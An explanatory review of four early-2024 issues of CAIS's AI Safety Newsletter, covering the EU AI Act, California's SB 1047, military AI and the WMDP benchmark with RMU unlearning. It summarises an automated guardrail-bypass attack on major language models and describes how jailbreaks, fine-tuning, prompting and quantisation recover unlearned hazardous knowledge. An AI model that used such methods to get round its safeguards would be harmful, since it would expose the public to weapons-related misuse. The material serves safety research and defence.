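# The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, January to March 2024

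## What was the AI Safety Newsletter, and what did its four issues of early 2024 contain?

The AI Safety Newsletter is a free email newsletter about artificial intelligence and its risks. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, has published it since April 2023. Four issues, numbered 29 to 32, came out between 4 January and 7 March 2024. Their main stories included the European Union's AI Act, a California bill on the largest AI models, the rush to buy AI chips, and a test CAIS helped build to measure dangerous knowledge in AI models.

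### The Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) exists to reduce what it calls "societal-scale risks" from AI, a phrase it uses in the title of its description of itself, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*. The phrase means harm to whole societies rather than a bad answer given to one user. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2023 CAIS paper, sorts the sources of such harm into four groups, which CAIS listed for researchers that year as malicious use, competitive pressures, organisational safety and rogue AIs. Dan Hendrycks, who has a doctorate in computer science from the University of California, Berkeley, directs CAIS and co-writes the newsletter.

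The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) does research, field-building and advocacy. *AISN #28* (2023), its review of the year, gives examples of each. The research included an automatic method for bypassing the safety guardrails of the language models GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2. Field-building is CAIS's term for drawing people into the subject and equipping them. By November 2023, CAIS had given about 200 users, working on 63 projects, free time on its computing cluster and had hosted a dozen philosophers for a seven-month fellowship. Its advocacy included advising governments, among them the British government before its AI Safety Summit, and publishing a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, whose signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

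CAIS also took a political position in that review, writing that reducing these risks "requires research and regulation" and that neither alone is sufficient. During 2024 it launched the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy arm that co-sponsored the California bill SB 1047. So when the newsletter covered regulation, its publisher had a declared interest in the outcome.

In its 2023 review, CAIS counted the newsletter as advocacy, one of the three parts, under communications and media. A year later, in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024), CAIS had moved it to field-building.

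### The newsletter and its readers

In an early description, the Center for AI Safety announced its *AI Safety Newsletter* as a weekly for a general audience, covering policy and world events as well as research. All four issues of early 2024 open with a statement that readers need no technical background.

CAIS reposts the newsletter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, and the forum's list of posts for the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2023) dates the first issue to 10 April 2023. Issues followed roughly weekly until early September, then about every two weeks through the autumn. Issues 30, 31 and 32 came after gaps of 20, 28 and 15 days, and issue 33 came 36 days later, on 12 April 2024. A reader in early 2024 was therefore getting a digest of several weeks' news.

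Bylines on the forum's copies of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* credit issues 29, 30 and 32 to Aidan O'Gara, Corin Katzke and Hendrycks. Issue 31, which led with SB 1047, lists only O'Gara and Hendrycks. The articles have no individual bylines and often use "we" to mean CAIS.

CAIS reported that subscribers to the *AI Safety Newsletter* tripled during 2024 to more than 24,000, which implies about 8,000 at the start of the year. The starting number may have been somewhat lower, because in December 2023 CAIS put the combined readership of its two newsletters at over 7,500. Growth since 2024 is hard to judge because the sign-up page shows "Over 23,000 subscribers" without a date. On the forum, the four issues drew three comments in total. The SB 1047 issue got the most points from readers' votes, 27, compared with 5 for issue 29, but forum members are not the general audience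 CAIS was writing for.

The second of the two newsletters, the ML Safety Newsletter ("ML" for machine learning), is older and more technical. In its ninth issue, the Center for AI Safety described it as a guide to empirical safety research for machine-learning researchers. The same issue announced the AI Safety Newsletter, which would appear more often, address a broader audience and cover more than technical papers. The two newsletters treated the work on guardrails differently. The ML Safety Newsletter reported which gradients the attack method uses and that it succeeded against GPT-4 in 47% of cases. Issue 17 of the AI Safety Newsletter covered the circumvention of guardrails alongside a new industry body and a Senate hearing.

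Both newsletters are still running in late 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Publications* lists them beside AI Frontiers, a site for expert commentary, and describes all three as ad-free and funded by donors. CAIS published 28 issues of the *AI Safety Newsletter* in 2023, 17 in 2024 and 22 in 2025, judging by the issue numbers and the dates in the podcast edition. The latest issue in the newsletter's archive is number 86, of 24 November 2026, and new issues have appeared about every two weeks since June. Laura Hiscott now writes it with Hendrycks. He is the only one of the three writers from early 2024 still on the byline.

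### What the four issues contained

Every issue in the period has three articles followed by a Links section of short news items. Most of the articles are several hundred words long, but the one on enforcing the EU Act, in issue 31, is two short paragraphs.

| Issue | Date (2024) | First article | Second article | Third article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 4 January | Provisional agreement on the EU AI Act | House letter on standards in AI safety research | *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft |
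| 30 | 24 January | Investment in computing power | Military AI | AI safety initiatives in Japan and Singapore |
| 31 | 21 February | SB 1047 in California | Lessons from the regulation of medical devices and dangerous pathogens | Enforcement of the EU AI Act and the new AI Office |
| 32 | 7 March | The WMDP benchmark and unlearning | Forecasting with language models | Private regulators for AI |

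Seven of the twelve articles concern regulation or public institutions: both pieces on the EU AI Act, and those on the House letter, Japan and Singapore, SB 1047, lessons from older regulators, and private regulators. The article on military AI could also be counted, but it deals with governments mainly as buyers and users of the technology.

The Links sections also varied in length. The Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) *AISN #29* has 12 items, *AISN #30* has 15, and *AI Safety Newsletter #32* has 18. Issue 31 followed the longest gap of the period and had 29 links from the preceding weeks, so many that CAIS sorted them by topic. They included news of a House task force on AI, which appeared again in issue 32 two weeks later. CAIS also used the section for its own notices, such as an invitation in issue 30 to apply for time on its cluster of 256 Nvidia A100 chips.

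Some technical terms recur in these articles. "Compute" is the computing power used to train or run AI systems. Developers measure training compute in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The EU agreement set its threshold for the strictest duties at 10²⁵ FLOP, and in January 2024 CAIS named only GPT-4 and Google's Gemini as above it. Both are general-purpose AI models, the EU's term for models that can do many different tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a benchmark of knowledge close to what an attacker would need for biological, chemical or cyber attacks. HarmBench, another CAIS project, is a framework for comparing automated attempts to make models behave harmfully, and the defences against them.

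Five subjects from these months got very unequal space:

| Subject | Issue 29 | Issue 30 | Issue 31 | Issue 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Full article | A clause on its military exemption | Article of two short paragraphs | Nothing |
| Compute | Only as a threshold in the EU article | Full article | Several links | One link, on stolen hardware and software secrets |
| WMDP | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Full article |
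| HarmBench | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Gemini's images | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | One link, two sentences long |

CAIS released HarmBench in February 2024, so its absence means something only for issues 31 and 32.

### Research standards, older regulators and other stories

Only the story about the House letter covered criticism of CAIS's own field. Members of both parties on the House science committee had written to NIST, the federal standards agency that had recently set up the US AI Safety Institute. They complained that findings in AI safety research are "often self-referential", that the work lacks the quality that comes from answering expert critics, and that researchers disagree even about definitions. CAIS conceded much of this. It wrote that a lot of the work appears in preprints and blog posts without peer review, and that deference to perceived authorities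 has concentrated effort on a few problems. It then pointed to its own workshops, fellowships and introductory materials. These might well make the field less insular by bringing in new people, but they do little about the missing peer review. CAIS acknowledged that meeting demands for rigour would take "further efforts".

Governments abroad were also building their own expertise. Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, had announced an AI safety institute in December 2023, along with 192 pages of draft guidelines for AI companies. Singapore had published a draft governance framework for generative AI and asked for comments by 15 March. The subtitle of issue 30 overstates this progress by referring to "National AI Safety Institutes" in both countries. By CAIS's own account, Japan's institute had yet to open, and the Singapore half of the article is about the framework and the government-linked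 foundation that drafted it rather than an institute.

In issue 31, CAIS considered two American regulators as possible models for AI regulation, drawing on a paper about each. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with about 18,000 staff and a budget of $8 billion, sorts medical devices into three risk classes and makes developers prove that a device is safe and effective before they sell it, though the process is slow and expensive. The Federal Select Agent Program licenses laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and toxins. By 2016 it had suspended or revoked the licences of at least 10 out of roughly 300 entities, and CAIS inferred that risky work "would have occurred by default" without it. The figure cannot establish this, since it counts violations under the rules and has no comparison with a world without them. CAIS had better grounds for its criticism that the programme works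 from a list of agents already known to be dangerous. An AI regulator built the same way would miss new hazards, and the paper on the programme recommended that AI regulators try to anticipate risks instead.

Military AI falls outside most of these schemes, and both the EU Act and the White House's executive order on AI exempt armed forces. CAIS argued that companies at least try not to release dangerous systems by accident, whereas armed forces want hazardous capabilities. It wrote the article because OpenAI had deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its rules for ChatGPT. An OpenAI spokesperson explained the change by pointing to cybersecurity work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. CAIS accepted that as a good reason but noted that the new wording did not rule out other military partnerships. It had modest hopes for the political declaration on military AI that 31 countries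 had endorsed by November 2023. The declaration neither bans lethal autonomous weapons nor requires a human to make decisions about lethal force, and its drafters had removed an earlier line on human control of nuclear weapons. CAIS cited the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to prevent collisions between their ships and planes as a precedent for cooperation between rivals.

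Issue 29 covered a lawsuit in which the *New York Times* objected that OpenAI had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without permission or payment, and that models from OpenAI and Microsoft could reproduce articles word for word. CAIS thought the copying was easier to fix, at least when a model takes text from a web search, because OpenAI could block it. The training complaint had higher stakes because the newspaper wanted OpenAI to either negotiate a price for the newspaper's data or destroy the models. CAIS presented both the newspaper's argument that journalism is a public good and the worry that paying for data would hurt open-source developers most, without taking a side.

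The forecasting story in issue 32 is the only one of these about a technical result from outside CAIS. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley had built a system in which a language model searches for news articles, selects the relevant ones, summarises them and estimates how likely an event is. They fine-tuned (further trained) it on data from several forecasting platforms. Across all the test questions, the system came close to matching the accuracy of many people's combined forecast, which is harder to match than a typical individual's. It did better than the crowd when it could choose which questions to answer. GPT-4 also forecast better than the older GPT-3.5, so CAIS expected further gains as models improved. CAIS welcomed the prospect of better-informed policymakers, but warned that work on forecasting could also make AI systems more capable in general, and advised researchers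 to prefer datasets and methods that would not carry over to other tasks.

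## How did it report the EU AI Act and California's SB 1047?

The EU's AI Act is a general law on artificial intelligence covering all 27 member states. SB 1047 was a California bill that would have set safety rules for developers of the largest models. CAIS reported on the Act as an outsider, in issues 29 and 31, but its Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047.

### The provisional agreement in issue 29

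The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which is made up of ministers from the member states, then amend and adopt them. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and negotiators for the three institutions agreed on its main terms in December 2023.

*Progress on the EU AI Act*, the lead article of issue 29, described how the Act sorts uses of AI by risk. The Act bans some uses, including social scoring (rating people on their behaviour and penalising those with low scores), predicting which individuals will commit crimes, and scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases. High-risk uses, such as pricing insurance or scoring credit, are allowed if they meet certain conditions. The Act adds no new requirements for most other uses.

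The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, with two tiers. All developers must meet transparency requirements, such as providing technical documentation, a summary of the training data and a copyright policy. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which the law treats as posing "systemic risks", must also test for those risks and protect the models against theft and attack. National authorities enforce most of the Act, but a new AI Office supervises general-purpose models and can demand documents or evaluate the models itself.

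The final law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, kept this structure. CAIS was writing before any full text was public, which accounts for some of the differences in detail:

| Subject | Issue 29 | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk line | Any model above 10²⁵ FLOP | Articles 51 and 52: the same figure, but as a presumption that a developer can contest. The Commission can also designate models below it |
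| Extra duties above the line | Evaluation, adversarial testing, cybersecurity, energy reporting | Article 55: the first three, plus mitigating risks and reporting serious incidents. Energy use is part of the basic documentation in Annex XI |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI | A duty attached to general-purpose models | Article 50: a duty for chatbots, deepfakes and similar systems, whatever model they use |
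| Military use | Exempt | Article 2: exempt if the system is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
| Maximum fines | 7% of annual revenue for banned uses, 3% for most other violations | Article 99: the same shares of worldwide turnover, or €35 million and €15 million where those are higher (for small firms, the lower amount) |
| Time to comply | Several months to two years | Article 113: six months to three years |

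### Four errors

Four statements in the article were wrong, and other passages in the same article contradict three of them.

In its second paragraph, CAIS wrote that the agreement contained "risk assessment and mitigation requirements for all general purpose AI systems". But only developers of models that pose systemic risks must assess and mitigate risks, as CAIS implied a few lines later when it described the two tiers. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers of all general-purpose models to document the model, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright, summarise the training data and cooperate with regulators. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose systemic risks.

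CAIS also wrote that the Act "will not apply to educational and research use". This is roughly right about research. Article 2 of the final text published by the Council of the EU exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and most research and testing before a product reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. But the Act has no exemption for education, which is one of the areas it regulates most closely. CAIS had listed systems that "evaluate educational outcomes" as high-risk in the previous paragraph.

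The third error was CAIS's statement that the agreement "bans private companies" from building and deploying systems for social scoring and predictive policing. The bans apply to public authorities too. The text, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, covers selling, supplying or using such a system and does not limit the ban to private companies. The Act's definitions of "provider" and "deployer" both include public authorities. A ban on predictive policing that left out the police would achieve little. The Commission's 2021 draft had applied the social scoring ban only to public authorities, and the negotiators widened it to everyone. Further down, CAIS correctly described the Act as applying to "private and public actors".

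CAIS's remaining error was telling readers that the Parliament and the Commission still had to vote on the AI Act, rather than the Parliament and the Council. The Commission does not vote on laws it has proposed.

The article also overstated the exemption for police, describing it as covering "law enforcement in cases of serious crime". *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament's press release on its vote, describes a narrower exemption. Police may use live facial recognition and similar tools only in listed situations, such as a search for a missing person, and with prior approval from a judge or an administrative authority. Using such tools on recorded footage counts as high-risk. The Act otherwise applies to police, and its high-risk list includes several of their uses of AI.

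### When the Act passed

Ambassadors of the member states endorsed the text of the AI Act on 2 February 2024. The Parliament approved it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council gave final approval on 21 May, as the Council of the EU's *AI Act* (2024) announced. European Sources Online, an information service on the EU, dates the signing to 13 June and publication to 12 July. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

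In issue 31, dated 21 February, the Center for AI Safety wrote that the EU "has passed its AI Act", three weeks before the Parliament voted and three months before the Council did. Rejection had become unlikely once the ambassadors agreed, but no institution had yet adopted the law. The same article said the AI Office was responsible for enforcing the rules on high-risk systems, but national authorities are responsible for most of that enforcement, as issue 29 had correctly reported.

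Issue 32 came out six days before the Parliament voted on the Act. The next issue, *Reassessing AI and Biorisk*, came out on 12 April and did not mention the vote. It included a link to an overview of the AI Office and a remark about Mistral, a French start-up that had lobbied against the Act, arguing that a small company could not comply, and then sold a stake to Microsoft. CAIS had told readers in February that the Act had passed, so it may have thought there was nothing left to report.

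### What has happened to the Act since

The rules on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Most leading developers signed the code, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. A developer that does not follow the code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

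Enforcement started on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect, according to the European Commission. Through the AI Office, the Commission can now fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

By then the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) had postponed the high-risk rules, which had also been due to apply on 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Legislators said that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Its amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus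 enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Issue 29 had opened with hiring and credit as its examples of what the Act regulates, and the rules for those uses will start to apply four years after the agreement it described.

Some of the changes made the rules stricter. The European Parliament and Council of the EU banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems made for other purposes if they foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The AI Office gained sole authority over most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and powers to inspect premises and impose fines. Legislators also noted that codes of practice have "limited legal effect". Unlike following an official EU standard, following a code does not create a legal presumption that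 a developer has complied.

### SB 1047 in issue 31

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and CAIS led issue 31 with it two weeks later. At the end of the article's first paragraph, CAIS disclosed in a parenthesis that the CAIS Action Fund was a sponsor of the bill. In California, sponsors are outside organisations that promote a bill and often help to draft it. CAIS did not name the other sponsors or quote any opponents.

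The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote that SB 1047 covered only models that might be more capable than every model already established as safe. Developers of these models would have to protect the weights (the numbers that training produces, which are enough to run a copy) from theft, and be able to shut the model down completely in an emergency. CAIS cited a RAND report suggesting that securing weights might take years. Developers would not be allowed to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of helping someone cause "critical harm", such as an attack with a biological weapon or damage above $500 million.

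Companies would certify their own compliance, and a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would collect the information. The state's attorney general could sue violators. Courts could impose fines of up to 30% of the cost of developing the model and, if the public were in imminent danger, order a company to shut the model down or delete it. Cloud companies would have to verify the identity of customers who wanted large amounts of compute. The bill would also protect whistleblowers, create a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and require developers to report incidents.

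The summary of SB 1047 is mostly accurate but omits the bill's compute threshold. The bill as introduced applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and to models of similar performance. Like the EU, California used compute as a rough stand-in for capability. CAIS described only the exemption for models no more capable than known safe ones, so a reader could not tell that the bill would affect very few companies. The summary also simplified the harms and penalties. The bill counted weapons as a harm only if they caused mass casualties, and it limited fines for a first violation to 10%.

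CAIS argued that the bill would write into law promises that some companies had already made, and that this mattered because commercial pressure could lead them to break those promises. As evidence, it said that OpenAI had gone from a nonprofit to a for-profit and that Microsoft and Facebook had "fired their responsible AI teams". Both claims were too strong. In February 2024 a nonprofit still controlled OpenAI's commercial arm. Microsoft had cut one ethics team but kept its central office for responsible AI, and Facebook's owner, Meta, had moved most of its responsible AI team to other groups.

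CAIS conceded two "important limitations": companies would certify themselves, and the bill would apply only to developers in California. The second concession was unnecessary. Wiener later stressed that the bill would cover any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based. CAIS also noted that the bill protected whistleblowers but did not reward them, whereas some other industries do.

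### Objections, the veto and SB 53

Opposition grew over the summer of 2024, and Wiener amended the bill repeatedly in response. Meta and other supporters of open models, whose weights anyone can download, objected that a developer cannot shut down copies on other people's computers and should not be held responsible for what others do with them. The amended bill limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, and made anyone who spent more than $10 million on further training responsible for the resulting model. Start-ups feared the cost of complying, so Wiener limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

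Anthropic objected to the new state office and to penalties for inadequate precautions before any harm had happened. In August, Wiener dropped the office and largely restricted penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI remained opposed, arguing that the federal government should set the rules for the most advanced models. Wiener replied that he too would prefer a federal law, but that Congress had not passed one.

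Amendments could not settle the disagreement over whether to regulate AI models or only their uses. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued that governments should regulate harmful applications of AI rather than the underlying technology, since a model's developer cannot foresee every use. The bill's supporters, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, thought that a sufficiently capable model could itself be dangerous and that its developer was best placed to test it before release.

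The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His reasoning was close to Ng's. He wrote that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost rather than on whether people used them in risky settings, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The EU had chosen to regulate both risky uses and large models.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. It has been in force since 1 January 2026. It keeps the 10²⁶ threshold, but most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. SB 53 kept the whistleblower protections and the plan for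 CalCompute. It dropped the shutdown requirement, the checks on cloud customers and the ban on releasing models that pose unreasonable risks. CAIS had welcomed SB 1047 as a step towards legal liability for developers that cause catastrophic harm, but SB 53 mainly makes developers liable for failing to make required disclosures or breaking their own published rules.

### Should AI companies choose their own regulators?

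Two weeks after its article on SB 1047, CAIS considered who should check compliance with AI laws. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, then an adviser to OpenAI, had proposed "regulatory markets". A government would set the outcomes AI companies must achieve and license private regulators to enforce them, and each company would hire one of those regulators. Clark and Hadfield argued that governments lack the specialised knowledge to write detailed rules themselves. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had praised the idea in the *Wall Street Journal*, predicting that private regulators would compete to innovate.

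The Center for AI Safety's *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs* predicted that private regulators would compete on leniency. A private regulator only needs to be strict enough to keep its licence, and it earns money by attracting AI companies, which have reason to prefer quick approvals and little scrutiny. A government may also enforce its own rules badly, but companies cannot then choose the most permissive enforcer.

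Clark and Hadfield answer this by letting the government revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients miss the required outcomes. Regulators would then compete to find cheaper ways to meet a fixed standard. CAIS replied that officials would need considerable expertise to notice a failing regulator, and that regulation was being outsourced because they lacked it. The reply is persuasive for catastrophic risks, where waiting for a bad outcome is not an acceptable test. It is weaker for harms that officials can measure routinely, since checking a result usually takes less expertise than designing the rules to achieve it.

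CAIS pointed to Britain's AI Safety Institute, which had hired 23 technical researchers since the previous May, as evidence that governments could build the expertise themselves. But in the same issue's Links section, it reported that a US spending deal would cut the budget of NIST, which houses the American institute, by 11%.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also considered a comparison with finance, where companies pay private firms to audit their accounts and rate their debt. CAIS thought this worked because investors lose money when the checks are poor and so insist on reputable firms, whereas an AI disaster could hurt billions of people who had never bought or invested in the product. The financial record is worse than CAIS suggested. Before the 2008 financial crisis, leading rating agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities that later collapsed, and the issuers paid for those ratings.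 If the agencies were lenient even when investors' own money was at stake, CAIS had more reason to worry about AI than it claimed.

The argument also applies to SB 1047. Self-certification, which CAIS had accepted as a limitation of the bill, gives a company even more freedom than choosing a lenient regulator. The version that reached Newsom added yearly audits by outside auditors hired by the developers. The attorney general's power to sue would have been the main protection against a lenient auditor.

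## What were WMDP and HarmBench, and how have they held up?

CAIS and its partners released WMDP and HarmBench in early 2024 to study how people could misuse language models. WMDP, which tests models for knowledge related to weapons, was the lead story in issue 32. HarmBench had come out a month earlier, on 6 February, but the text of issues 29 to 34 does not mention it.

### Writing questions about dangerous knowledge

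AI companies and governments already had tests for dangerous knowledge, but most were private and covered only a few routes to misuse. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, wanted a broad test that any researcher could use. They brought together more than twenty universities, consultants and companies to create it, according to CAIS's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*.

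The questions and answers in a public test might help an attacker, so the experts began with threat models, which are accounts of the steps an attacker would have to complete. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) divides a chemical attack into obtaining materials, making the substance, purifying and checking it, moving it undetected, and using it. Its cyber model follows an intrusion from reconnaissance to keeping control of the hacked machine. The experts then wrote multiple-choice questions about knowledge that precedes a dangerous step or is closely related to it. One question is which mutation often appears when poliovirus adapts to growth in cell culture.

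At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team dropped any that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more specialists judged every question in biology and chemistry, where most of the concern lay. Lawyers then helped the team check the set against American export controls.

WMDP had 4,157 questions at release. By the end of April 2024 it had 3,668, of which 1,987 were on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. The screening for sensitive material took place before release, so it does not explain why 489 questions were later removed.

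In that screening, the team removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, then used them to test whether the public questions were a good proxy. A small open model, Zephyr-7B, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after the researchers removed its knowledge of the subject. This is decent evidence that the public questions track more dangerous knowledge, although it comes from one model and both sets are multiple-choice. It does not show that a high-scoring model would help someone carry out an attack.

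### How the unlearning method works

Developers usually try to prevent misuse by training a model to refuse dangerous requests. The model still has the dangerous knowledge, and people can get at it with a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the refusals) or by fine-tuning the model. Unlearning aims to remove that knowledge, so that a jailbroken model can't provide it.

Li and colleagues called their first method CUT and its replacement RMU, for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. Both work on a model's activations. A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to predict what comes next.

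RMU starts with two copies of a model. One stays frozen as a reference, while the researchers train the other on two kinds of text. The "forget" text covers the dangerous subjects and includes the biology papers that the experts used to write questions. The "retain" text is ordinary material from Wikipedia. Each kind has its own loss, a number that training is designed to minimize.

The forget loss pushes the activations on dangerous text towards a meaningless target:

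$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2\right]$$

Here *M*(*t*) stands for the activations for token *t* at one chosen layer, and *L*ₓ is the number of tokens in the passage *x*. The vector **u** is a random direction, chosen once and fixed throughout training. The constant *c* sets how far training pushes the activations in that direction. With a suitable *c*, the activations on dangerous text grow so large that later layers cannot process them properly.

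The retain loss penalises any change from the frozen copy on ordinary text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Training minimises the sum of the two, with a weight α that sets how much preserving ordinary knowledge counts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

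The researchers needed to adjust the weights of only three layers, which keeps the method cheap enough for large models.

Unlike RMU, CUT steered activations in a direction meant to represent a novice. In issue 32, the Center for AI Safety told readers that CUT "retrains models to behave like novices" in dangerous subjects. Further experiments showed that this explanation was wrong, because CUT worked by making the activations larger and the direction hardly mattered. RMU therefore uses a random direction, and it performs as well as CUT.

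### What unlearning removed

The table gives the percentage of questions that three open models answered correctly before and after RMU. Guessing would score 25%. MMLU is a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. Two of them, virology and computer security, are close to the subjects the researchers wanted to remove.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
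| WMDP, biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP, cyber | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU, computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

RMU did much better than three older unlearning methods, which either left most of the dangerous knowledge in place or badly damaged the model. CAIS's announcement that CUT had reduced scores "to random chance" is a little too strong for RMU, whose scores remain three to nine points above guessing. Each subject has more than a thousand questions, so gaps of that size are unlikely to be due to luck.

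The losses in neighbouring subjects are a bigger problem. Two of the three models did about as well as guessing in introductory virology, which nurses and biology students need. This is hard to see in the overall MMLU score, which averages over many unrelated subjects. CAIS had told newsletter readers that performance in other domains "does not degrade", but Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU "unlearns too much". This happened partly because they used general Wikipedia articles as the retain text, which gave the model little indication of which biology to keep. The researchers had collected harmless biology and computing texts for this purpose, but training on them brought back some of the knowledge RMU was meant to remove.

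The WMDP paper did not try to make models unlearn chemistry, because its researchers doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability. For biology and cybersecurity, it suggested that companies keep the original model available to approved users, such as virologists and security staff, after verifying their identities. This would protect legitimate research, but only where a company controls access to the model.

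### Recovering the knowledge

In issue 32, CAIS acknowledged CUT's main weakness, saying that fine-tuning can restore the knowledge and that CUT therefore does not reduce the risk from open models. A company that keeps its weights private can let customers fine-tune a model and then reapply unlearning before the customers use it.

The evidence on jailbreaks was weaker than the newsletter's phrase "robustness against adversarial attacks" suggests. Li and colleagues tried one automated attack on two prompts. It succeeded within 50 steps against the original Yi-34B, whereas the unlearned version was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, or about seven hours. The difference is striking, but a test of one attack on two prompts provides little evidence about other attacks.

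Other attacks succeeded. In August 2024 Nathaniel Li, the first author of the WMDP paper, and other colleagues reported that people had recovered biological knowledge from unlearned models through ordinary conversations. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies in which researchers had recovered unlearned knowledge through prompts alone, by examining a model's internal workings, or with a small amount of further training. Aidan O'Gara, who had co-written issue 32, also co-wrote the review.

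Barez and colleagues also raised a problem that better engineering might not fix. A capable model may be able to work out a dangerous fact by combining harmless ones, and a developer cannot remove all the harmless facts without ruining the model. They thought unlearning was better suited to privacy, where the task is to delete particular records rather than an ability. The objection is serious for RMU's purpose, and it becomes stronger as models get better at reasoning.

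Research since then has mostly tried to make unlearning more precise or to avoid changing the weights. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) treats RMU as the leading example of its type but criticises it and similar methods for disturbing activations indiscriminately, when dangerous and harmless knowledge overlap inside a model. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, pointed out that storing a model's weights at lower precision, a routine way to save memory, can partly undo unlearning. Their method leaves the weights unchanged and redirects activations whenever a question comes close to a forbidden subject. The knowledge stays in the model, so this too protects only models whose developers control how they run.

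Filtering the training data protects open models better, because a model cannot easily recover what it never learned. For *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts about biological threats from the training data and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models withstood further training on 300 million tokens of such texts, far more than earlier safeguards had, and filtering did not make them noticeably worse at unrelated tasks. They could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, so a model with a search tool would need other protection. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it cannot help with models already released.

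### Does the knowledge matter?

WMDP rests on the premise that a model's knowledge could make an attack more likely. In issue 33, five weeks after presenting the benchmark, the Center for AI Safety reported evidence against that premise, at least for the models of the time. OpenAI and the research institute RAND had each asked people to plan a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. Neither found that the models made a significant difference. In Anthropic's similar trials for Claude 3, people with an unrestricted model were slightly more accurate and efficient, but not by enough to trigger an internal review.

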